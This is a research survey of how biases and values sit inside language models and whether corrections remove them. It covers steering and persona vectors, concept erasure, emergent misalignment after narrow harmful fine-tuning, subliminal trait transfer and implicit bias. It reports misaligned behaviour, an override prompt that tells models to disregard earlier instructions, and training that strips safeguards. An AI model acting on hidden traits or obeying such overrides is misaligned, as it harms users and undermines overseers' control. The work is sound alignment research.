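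Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that the stereotypes were still in the numbers after the correction. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". When a program sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two clusters without gender labels, the clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words also predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

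### What concept erasure guarantees

Later work made clearer what removing a concept can achieve. *LEACE* (2023) presents a method for erasing a concept, such as gender, from vectors so that no linear classifier, meaning one that uses a weighted sum as the lender's model does, can detect it. The paper proves that, for the usual kinds of loss, such a classifier can do no better than giving everyone the same answer exactly when every group has the same average vector. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

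x_new = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the data so that the numbers vary equally and independently, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

Nonlinear detectors may still find a concept that linear ones cannot. Suppose half of group A has a value of −1 and the other half has 1, while everyone in group B has 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way can't tell them apart, but squaring the values separates them perfectly. The LEACE paper suggests that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear detector without damaging other information, unless we know in detail how the data arose.

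They tested the method on short biographies, using vectors from BERT, an early language model, to predict each person's profession. The gap in the table is the typical difference in how often the classifier correctly identified women's and men's professions.

| Vectors and classifier | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased | 77.3% | 0.084 |
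| Gender erased, classifier trained again | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Training the classifier again brought back much of the gap, although the vectors still satisfied the guarantee. This is possible because the groups can have equal averages overall and unequal averages within a profession. Suppose the women are 80 nurses and 20 surgeons, and the men are 20 nurses and 80 surgeons. The first number in each vector is 1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon, so it averages 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. If another number records gender, LEACE will use it to subtract 0.6 from the first number for every woman and add 0.6 for every man. Both averages are now 0, but the first number is 0.4 for female nurses and 1.6 for male nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines this kind of leakage and considers a stricter condition, which applies separately within each value of the label the classifier predicts.

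### Steering vectors and task vectors

A developer can also add to a direction instead of removing it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a simple recipe that needs only two prompts, such as "love" and "hate". The developer runs both through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one from the other to get a steering vector v. When the model later processes a different text, the developer changes its activations h at that layer to

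h_new = h + αv

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. If the two prompts produced (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 3), then v is (2, 0, −1), and an α of 0.5 adds (1, 0, −0.5). A later version, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises, averages the differences over many pairs of prompts and adds the result at every token.

A task vector τ applies similar arithmetic to the parameters θ before and after fine-tuning:

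τ = θ_after − θ_before

θ_new = θ_before + λτ

Adding the task vector to the original model's parameters with λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and λ = −1 moves the parameters equally far in the opposite direction. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Fine-tuning the original model on harmless comments instead worked less well.

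Subtraction also removes anything else the fine-tuning changed. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtracting plain task vectors could not make Llama-2-7B much less toxic without harming its other abilities. The toxicity vector shared components with vectors from unrelated training, such as training on physics books and Roman novels. Subtracting only the part unique to toxicity worked better.

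Task vectors change the parameters, so anyone who copies the edited model gets the edit too. Steering acts only while the model runs, so an operator can switch it on for one conversation and off for the next, and a copy of the parameters does not include it. LEACE also acts while the model runs, erasing a concept from its activations, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues altered the stored vectors. The distinction is partly one of convenience, because adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as adding a constant to the layer's output, which a developer could save as extra parameters.

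### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to character traits such as "evil" and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right), and called the resulting directions persona vectors. Starting from a description of the trait in ordinary language, they used one set of prompts to make the model display the trait and another to make it do the opposite. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers kept the answers that clearly matched their prompts. The persona vector is the average activation over the answers that display the trait minus the average over those that display the opposite.

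Developers can use the same vector to check training data. They run a proposed training answer through the model and measure how far the model's activations lie along the vector for "evil". Answers that score unusually high are more likely to teach the trait, even if a human reader would see nothing wrong with them. Lambert notes that the vectors can also help correct unwanted traits that fine-tuning introduced.

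Steering can harm a model's other abilities, and the amount of harm varies between models. In *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards ten human values and tested them on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Steering with average differences lowered a Qwen model's score from 72.6% to 65.7%, but a Llama 3 model lost less than a point and a Llama 2 model gained slightly. Supervised fine-tuning towards the same values lowered each model's score by between 2 and 3 points.

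In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for persona vectors in copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved at different points in its training. They had each copy continue stories about a character called Alex, rather than follow instructions. In one version, Alex intends to cause harm and finds a neighbour's lost wallet. They could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. The "evil" vector reached nearly its full effect early, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

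Vectors from early in pretraining could also steer the finished chat model, which supports the view that post-training draws on characters the base model has already learned. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Quite different directions can therefore push a model towards the same trait, so a vector that steers a model isn't necessarily the one the model itself uses.

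Failure to find a vector for a trait is also weak evidence that the trait is absent. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that models strongly resisted steering towards traits at odds with their safety training, such as self-interest. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), when the standard method misses a vector, researchers can sometimes recover it from a related fine-tuned model.

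### Values in particular neurons

A neuron in a language model is a small unit within a layer. It multiplies its own fixed vector by its current activation and adds the result to the layer's output. Several recent studies try to find the neurons that matter for a particular value.

For *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025), Su, Zhang and colleagues had models answer questions about everyday dilemmas while playing a person who held a value or its opposite. They counted a neuron as value-related if how often it was active differed between the two roles by at least 3 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most about 57 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer (under 0.4%) qualified, and most of these were in the middle layers. They then amplified the neurons that supported a value and suppressed those that opposed it. On a five-point scale for openness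 to change, the edited model scored 4.68, compared with 4.20 to 4.42 when they chose the neurons with three other methods. Editing the same number of random neurons made little difference.

Yang and colleagues used a similar method to reduce what they call value leakage, in which strengthening one value also strengthens others. They trained a linear classifier to recognise each value in the model's activations, then selected the neurons whose vectors were closest to the classifier's direction or its opposite. Editing amplifies the first group and suppresses the second. With an editing strength of 0.9, an activation of 2 rises to 3.8 in the first group and falls to 0.2 in the second. Before editing, Llama 3 chose the option that reflected achievement in 6% of test questions. Ordinary steering raised this to 28% and neuron editing to 52%.

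Yang and colleagues measured leakage by dividing the unintended increase in a value by the increase from targeting that value directly. The average ratio was 0.67 for ordinary steering and 0.40 for neuron editing. Neuron editing was more precise but still had large side effects on other values, mostly closely related ones. The team does not expect to eliminate these effects, because the psychological theory behind the ten values also treats some of the values as related.

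The location of social bias is less consistent. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies that mostly found it in the final layers, and in some models in the early layers as well. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) traced demographic and gender bias in GPT-2 and Llama 2 to a small number of layers. But the components responsible changed after fine-tuning, even on tasks that had nothing to do with bias. Removing these components reduced biased outputs but also made the models worse at unrelated tasks, such as recognising names, which suggests that the components also have other functions.

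### Moral judgement and other judgements

A component that affects a model's moral answers might respond to morality, to any judgement of behaviour, or just to the word "morally". Liga, Yu and Magnini (*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, 2026) tested these possibilities on attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens, in 14 models. They measured a head's effect by copying its output from one version of a phrase, such as comforting a crying child, into another, such as mocking the child, and recording how much the model's verdict changed. In each model they selected the ten heads that seemed most specific to moral phrases.

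They then tested these heads on new pairs of phrases. Some pairs differed morally, while others differed in manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who did not know the purpose of the study checked the categories. The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on the others, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt included "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. The supposedly moral heads were part of a general system for evaluation, so editing them would probably also change how the model judges a rude remark or a risky shortcut.

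On 400 scenarios from a separate ethics test, removing the heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while removing ten random heads eliminated 1% to 3%. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, the models gave the annotators' answer between 81% and 92% of the time. But this ability to tell the categories apart had little influence on the verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction associated with moral words weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by 2% to 11%.

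In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found distinguishable directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and shifted models' moral answers by steering along them. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also found separate directions, with a modest component in common. A model can represent fairness and loyalty differently and still use the same heads to judge both.

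### How narrow training can change a model broadly

If different kinds of bad behaviour depend on the same internal features, training a model on one of them may encourage the rest. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on answers containing code with security flaws. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, the models also began to behave badly when asked ordinary questions unrelated to code. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, did not occur when the code was secure or when the prompt had requested insecure code for teaching.

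*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in four open models using subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. After training on 5,400 such examples, the models gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of unrelated questions. Models trained on good advice about the same subjects almost never gave misaligned answers.

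The team used sparse autoencoders to see what had changed inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. People can guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. The harmful training had strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to make a chatbot drop its restrictions, and had weakened features for refusal and empathy.

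Steering along a single feature could produce or reduce misalignment. In one Gemma model, strengthening a feature for a "harmful" chatbot character raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with the 35% that fine-tuning had caused. In another Gemma model that had become misaligned, weakening a different feature lowered the rate to about 1%. About one in five of the selected features could cause misalignment, while random features almost never did.

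If a model has already learned to imitate villains, fine-tuning can easily fit examples of harmful medical advice by strengthening that character, which also makes other villainous behaviour more likely. Evidence from GPT-4o is consistent with this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that the feature that most strongly caused misalignment in that model was most active on pretraining texts that quoted morally questionable characters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning helped to predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards.

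The explanation is still incomplete. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features and found many stories about villains and domination. Models did not reliably become misaligned when fine-tuned on those pages, but they did when fine-tuned on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material. The format or wording of the examples must therefore matter as well as their content.

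Bad tendencies do not all depend on one feature. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 41%. Steering the trained model towards honesty raised its score on an honesty test above the original model's, but it still gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time. Honesty and good behaviour in general seem to overlap only partly.

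### Does a successful edit show where the value is?

Many of these studies infer that a component holds a value because editing it changes the model's behaviour. The lender's model shows why this can be wrong. Suppose a weight of −2 on a postcode gives its residents scores that are too low, and nearly all of them use the same bank branch. Adding 2 to the weight on that branch corrects the scores of residents who use it, but the cause is still the weight on the postcode, so a resident who banks elsewhere will still score too low.

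Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the inference on facts. They used causal tracing to find where GPT-J, an open language model, stores facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers at a time. The layers that bring back the right answer seem to contain the fact.

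Next they edited the parameters at various layers to make the model give a false answer, and compared the results for 652 facts. On average the edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success. Adding the causal tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%, so knowing where a fact seemed to be stored barely helped in deciding where to change it.

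Whether the best layers to edit are the ones where tracing locates a fact may depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in blanks. In one, the layers where tracing located facts were also the best layers to edit, with a correlation of 0.98, but in the other the correlation was only 0.33. These experiments concern facts, and values may be different. But Vetter and colleagues found a similar mismatch when studying misalignment, where the features that fine-tuning changed most were not the most effective ones to steer.

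Another experiment compares edits to activations and parameters more directly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a model that gave misaligned answers 17% of the time after fine-tuning. Removing one direction from its activations at every layer reduced the rate to 0.25%, but removing the same direction from the parameter changes made by fine-tuning reduced it only to 13%. The misaligned answers depended on the direction, but most of the parameter changes responsible did not point along it. Those changes apparently produced activity along the direction indirectly, through later layers.

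To establish that a component holds a value, researchers would need to show that removing it eliminates the corresponding tendency, that editing other parts of the model works less well, and that the component does not mainly serve another purpose. Liga and colleagues checked more of these conditions than most researchers. On their own pairs of phrases, removing the ten heads reduced the preference for the better phrase by only a fifth to a quarter, so most of that preference must have come from other parts of the model.

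### Whose labels define a direction

Almost every method here begins with examples that someone labelled. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose the gendered word pairs and the words that should be neutral. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by American politicians to locate a partisan direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) uses pairs of answers labelled left-leaning and right-leaning to find political neurons. Su and colleagues had GPT-4o write their descriptions of each value. Vetter and colleagues chose features to test by reading explanations of them.

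The labels determine which direction researchers look for and what they call it, but they do not create the tendency, since editing random neurons has little effect. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* also reports an attempt to sort a model's moral activations into groups without labels. The groups hardly matched the usual moral categories, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that contrasting sets of examples often differ in length, grammar or format as well as in the intended property, so the resulting direction may represent one of those differences instead of the property it is labeled with.

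Researchers also tend to discard examples that people disagree about. Liga and colleagues kept a pair of phrases only if at least four of their five annotators agreed on which version was better. This is sensible for studying how a model makes judgements, but a developer who steers a model along a direction found this way has no evidence about what it will do on questions where people's values conflict.

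## Do later corrections remove earlier values or only cover them?

Developers usually judge a correction by the model's answers. Better answers can mean that the correction removed the old tendency from the parameters, or that it added something strong enough to outweigh it, as the lender's bonus for a bank branch outweighed its penalty on a postcode. The difference matters because people keep training, prompting and copying models after developers correct them.

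### Training on two groups' opinions

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, published in October 2026, gives the most direct evidence. The researchers took questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and kept those on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They compared Democrats with Republicans (200 questions), college graduates with people with a high school education or less (156), and evangelical Protestants with everyone else (104). For training, they reworded half of the questions in 25 ways each. They then tested the models on the original wording of those questions and on the half not used in training.

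For each pair of groups, the team made eleven training sets with the same questions but different answers. In the party sets, for example, the share of answers taken from Democrats rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and the remaining answers came from Republicans.

The team trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. They began with supervised fine-tuning because the base models almost always picked the first option, whatever the question. Some models received no further training. Others were then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order, for a total of five training sequences. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces the ones that score best. The researchers used eight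 answers per question and rewarded those that matched a target, drawn from one group or the other in proportion to the mixture.

They measured a model's leaning with an agreement score:

agreement = n₁ ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's most common answer, and n₂ is the same for the second group. A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with each group equally often. If p is the first group's share of the training answers, then

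amplification = agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5

A Llama model fine-tuned on answers that were 60% Democratic gave the Democrats' answer to about 72 of every 100 questions on which its answer matched either party's. Its agreement score was therefore 0.72, and its amplification was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12.

On the questions covered in training, average amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and training sequence. Some of this arises because the researchers counted only each model's most probable answer, which can hide the minority's share just as majority vote does. When they scored the probabilities of all the options instead, amplification shrank for all five sequences but remained. When the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, amplification mostly disappeared, although their leanings still followed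 the mixture.

On questions the training had not covered, the leanings moved in the same direction but less far, so the models had learned something more general than a list of answers. What they learned may not have been entirely political, because when the researchers listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too. The options form a scale, so a model can partly imitate a group by favouring high or low option numbers. Scores on three standard tests of social bias also did not consistently follow the leanings. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how trained tendencies persist than about political opinions.

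### Training a leaning away

The researchers tested whether more training could undo a political leaning. They started with eleven models from each family, fine-tuned on the eleven party mixtures. The Llama models' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The researchers then varied the mixture in the last stage of training, looking for one that brought agreement back to 0.5.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning balanced every model, using mixtures with between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. DPO left more of the old leaning in place. A Llama model fine-tuned only on Republicans' answers still leaned Republican after DPO on a mixture that was 60% Democratic, and came close to balance at 70%. GRPO could not balance the same model, which still leaned Republican even when every target answer came from Democrats.

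GRPO's failure probably comes from how it learns. It judges each answer against the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If all eight answers are wrong, they all get a reward of zero, so none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from them. A model that gives the Democrats' answer 1% of the time will give it at least once in eight attempts on only about 8% of questions.

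The table compares the five sequences. Amplification figures are averages over the three models and three pairs of groups. In the last column, "fine-tuning" alone means a second round of fine-tuning.

| Training sequence | Average amplification | Models that no mixture could balance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15 points | 0 of 33 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 17 points | At most 6 of 33 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO | 9 points | At most 6 of 33 |
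| Fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO | 4 points | 17 of 33 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO | 13 points | 10 of 33 |

The sequence that exaggerated imbalances least was also the worst at removing them, but results varied between model families. Eight of the eleven OLMo models never reached balance with DPO followed by GRPO, while all eleven did with the order reversed.

Part of the advantage of supervised fine-tuning may come from its step size, which was 40 times larger than the one used for DPO and GRPO. Larger steps make it easier to overwrite what a model learned before. The comparison is still realistic, because developers commonly use smaller steps for preference optimisation.

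### Equal scores and different histories

Two models can have the same agreement score even if one has always leaned that way and the other used to lean the opposite way. To test whether this history matters, the team tried to push 297 Llama models away from their current leanings. They measured the flip rate, which is how often a model switched to the other group's answer on questions where it had given its preferred group's answer.

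The researchers pushed the models in five ways, three of which appear in the table. The first was an override prompt that told the model to disregard earlier instructions and choose a particular option. The second used a task vector to halve the change that the last stage of training had made to the parameters. The third was fine-tuning on 40 examples of the other group's answers. The flip rates are for models with two stages of training.

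| Leaning after first stage | Leaning after last stage | Override prompt | Last stage halved | 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Republican | Democratic | 2% | 59% | 37% |
| Republican | Republican | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Neutral | Republican | 10% | 11% | 36% |
| Democratic | Republican | 6% | 48% | 35% |

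Halving the last stage flipped about half of the answers when that stage had reversed an earlier leaning, and almost none when the two stages agreed. Suppose a single number represents a model's leaning, with positive values meaning Democratic. One model gets −3 from its first stage and +5 from its last, while another gets +1.5 and +0.5. Both end at 2 and give the same answers. When the last stage's contribution is halved, the first model falls to −0.5 and starts giving Republican answers, while the second only falls to 1.75.

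This result shows that an agreement score cannot predict how a model will respond to later edits of its parameters. It does not show that the old leaning survived the correction. Even if the last stage had cancelled every change made by the first, halving the last stage's changes would bring half of the first stage's changes back.

The results from override prompts suggest that the earlier values were not just covered. An override prompt flipped only 2% of answers in models that had gone from Republican to Democratic, compared with 39% in models that had started out neutral. If the Republican leaning had only been covered, the prompt should have flipped more answers in the first group than in the second. The difference may come from how certain the models were. Fine-tuning on one group's answers alone made models almost certain of their choices, while a balanced mixture left them very unsure.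 Later training may have changed the answers without reducing that certainty.

### Passing a leaning to another model

A leaning can also outlast the model that first had it. Developers often use distillation, which means training a smaller model, the student, on the answers of a larger one, the teacher. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* used pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leanings and gave them ordinary tests, which involved filling gaps in sentences, answering exam questions or solving school mathematics problems. None of the questions asked for an opinion. The study then fine-tuned small Llama, Qwen and OLMo students on 5,000 answers from one test at a time.

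The students picked up their teachers' leanings, though only slightly. On covered questions, opposed teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 percentage points on average, and their students' scores differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points. The students' difference was in the expected direction for every student model, pair of groups, training sequence and test. Answering habits could explain some of this difference, since opposed teachers differed by up to 65 points in how often they chose option 1 in the sentence test. But students trained on written solutions to mathematics problems, which have no options to choose from, also picked up the leanings.

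In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a more striking case, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a favourite animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal, but a student model trained on the numbers still acquired the preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models and a Qwen model.

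Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters. They also gave a mathematical reason why shared starting parameters help. If a student and teacher start from the same parameters, then under certain conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about.

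*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. A prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much as a steering vector would, and the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. When the researchers reset the student's activations along that vector to their original values, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. Different models represent concepts along different directions, so training on one model's numbers should do little to pass a trait to another model. In one test, steering an OLMo model towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait.

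Newer evidence shows that transfer between different models is possible but usually weak. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students on number sequences and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no added preference. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical increase among those students.

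| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest of these shares was well above chance. But the models were small, and the preferences were mostly for animals. In Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between models than within one. These results are consistent with the small differences among the Llama teachers' students, most of which came from other model families.

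The preference can be transmitted through how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, the transfer was still 40% to 92% of the original in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A filter for objectionable opinions would remove nothing in either case.

Measuring the teacher's own preference is not a complete safeguard either. In a related experiment, students learned from their teachers' next-token probabilities. Teachers with about the same measured preference passed on very different amounts of it, depending on whether statements of the preference came at the start or the end of their training documents.

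### Fair answers and biased associations

The opinion experiments created leanings on purpose. Commercial chat models have had much more varied training, and researchers use indirect tests to look for leftover bias in them. Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that models that seemed unbiased when asked directly could still show bias in such tests.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted a method from psychology by asking eight chat models, now several generations old, to attach one of two group labels to each word in a list. GPT-4 did very well on direct tests of bias. For example, when a question didn't give enough information to identify the right person, it said so 98% of the time. But when it had to label words "black" or "white", it labeled all eight pleasant words in one list "white" and all eight unpleasant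 ones "black". Across the models, the researchers found biased associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

The team also tested GPT-4's decisions by having it write short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then asking which of them should apply to be an executive and which a secretary. It was more likely to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. On average, biases in decisions like this were weaker than those in word associations.

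Word tests can be misleading about what a correction did. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3 70B, which share the same pretraining. Post-training reduced agreement with openly racist statements from 50% to 8%, but it raised the share of biased pairings in the word test from 64% to 91%, where 50% would mean no preference. If post-training had only covered an old bias, the share of biased pairings would probably have stayed about the same.

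Sun and colleagues suggest that the chat model represents "black" and "white" as colours in this test, so the safeguards it learned for questions about race have no effect. When they replaced the activations for the two words in a smaller Llama model with activations from a prompt that was clearly about race, biased pairings fell from 97% to 71%.

The test may also partly measure associations with colours. People describe moods and humour as black without referring to anyone's race. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, 38.5% of the chat model's pairings were biased, which is below the neutral level. Bai and colleagues also found their strongest racial bias with the word "black" and less with African names. The word test may therefore overstate how much racial bias post-training leaves in place.

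In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied a model making a decision closer to the lender's. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, which suggested either a Black or a White American. Google's Gemma 3 approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence. Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until near the final layer.

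They then added that difference as a steering vector at sensitive layers, which could reverse almost all of the decisions it targeted. The effect was much stronger in one direction than the other, and the stronger direction in a Qwen model was the weaker one in Gemma. Training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer was also enough to make the model consistently biased.

This is weak evidence of a bias that affects ordinary applicants, though it is reasonable to worry about a model that someone can tamper with so easily. Any model that can read a name will represent it somehow. The researchers also multiplied the difference by 5 to 40, making it far larger than a name produces by itself.

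### Whether a hidden bias matters in use

A bias that appears only in special tests may do little harm. The mortgage decisions were fair unless somebody interfered with the model, and most lenders would care more about the decisions than about the activations. Some tests of decisions find the reverse of the expected bias. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, describes experiments that changed only the names and pronouns in job applications. The models rated women and people of colour above White men with the same qualifications. A model can therefore associate a group with unpleasant words and still favour its members in a decision, perhaps because post-training overcorrected.

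In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found biased associations in all of them, most strongly for race and socioeconomic status. Stronger associations were correlated with more discriminatory choices in medical tasks. This does not show that the associations caused the choices, but it suggests that word tests can sometimes warn of real problems.

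Jia and colleagues also found that having the models reason step by step did not significantly reduce the bias. Apsel and Jones (2026) report in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that reasoning does reduce it in some cases. An operator who relies on reasoning as a safeguard would need to test it on the decisions the model will make.

A hidden tendency also matters more if the model will change after release. Tripathy and Buckmann cite earlier work in which training on a few examples removed a model's safeguards, sometimes when the training had an unrelated purpose. Fine-tuning on mathematics had a similar effect on Maini and colleagues' models. A bank can rely on tests of a fixed model's decisions, but if it keeps fine-tuning the model, it has to repeat those tests after each round.

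### A test for removal

A relapse does not prove that a correction only covered the old tendency. A model can also forget what it learned recently, and most models will adopt a bias if trained to. Researchers therefore need to test whether a corrected model adopts the tendency more readily than a model that never had it.

Researchers could test whether a correction removed a tendency or only covered it by training a control model that gives the same answers as the corrected model, with the same confidence, but never had the tendency. They would then push both models towards the tendency in the same way. If the corrected model moved further, some trace of the tendency had remained. If both moved equally far, the test would have detected no trace, but a different kind of push might still reveal one, so no single test can prove complete removal.

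The appendix to *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* has the data for a rough version of this test. Models that were neutral after their first stage can serve as controls for models that had leaned the opposite way. The table shows how many answers flipped after the researchers fine-tuned each kind of model on 40 opposing examples.

| Last stage and final leaning | Covered questions: once opposite | Covered questions: once neutral | Uncovered questions: once opposite | Uncovered questions: once neutral |
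|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Democratic | 21% | 18% | 51% | 47% |
| Fine-tuning, Republican | 24% | 17% | 44% | 43% |
| DPO, Democratic | 63% | 35% | 81% | 51% |
| DPO, Republican | 48% | 50% | 69% | 53% |

After a second round of supervised fine-tuning, models that had once leaned the opposite way relapsed only slightly more than the controls, so the second round seems to have removed most of the old leaning. After DPO, they relapsed considerably more than the controls in three of the four comparisons, which suggests DPO left part of the old leaning in place. This agrees with the earlier finding that DPO needs a larger majority of opposing answers to restore balance.

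The comparison is only approximate. Each figure is an average over three to five Llama models, all trained on party opinions. The corrected models and the controls did not always train on the same mixtures, and nobody matched their scores or confidence. Supervised fine-tuning may also have removed more because it used a larger step size. A stricter test would use comparable step sizes for both methods, match each corrected model with its own control, and include fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to politics, such as mathematics.

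## Should developers correct the model or the data?

The lender has two ways to help the applicants its officers marked down. It can find better labels for the old files and train a new model, or it can keep its model and correct the scores or decisions. Some corrections made after training leave part of the old bias in place, which is a reason to prefer new labels. But people also disagree about cost, speed and who should decide what a system favours.

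### Arguments for repairing the data

Repairing the data can remove the cause of a problem. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) criticises developers who choose a fairness measure and adjust a model until the measured gap closes, without asking why the gap exists or how the new decisions will affect people. In the example with three score bands, enforcing equal opportunity increased the number of loans to group B's defaulters from 2 to 10. A default can damage a borrower's credit record, so some of the people the correction was meant to help may find it harder to borrow later.

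The hospital algorithm is a strong case for starting with the data. Its scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so a developer who compared the scores with the recorded costs would have found little to correct. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health, and changing the label greatly reduced it.

Better labels also help everyone who uses the dataset later. If AffectNet's annotators had labelled faces without the gender stereotype, the network that labelled the rest of the collection would have learned from better examples.

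Another argument for correcting the data is that it is more democratic. People can read a category such as "hate speech" and object to how a company defines it, which they cannot do with a single parameter among billions. Smart and colleagues want annotators to be able to challenge their instructions, and Muhumuza and colleagues want companies to recruit raters from the communities that abusive posts target.

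### Arguments for correcting the model

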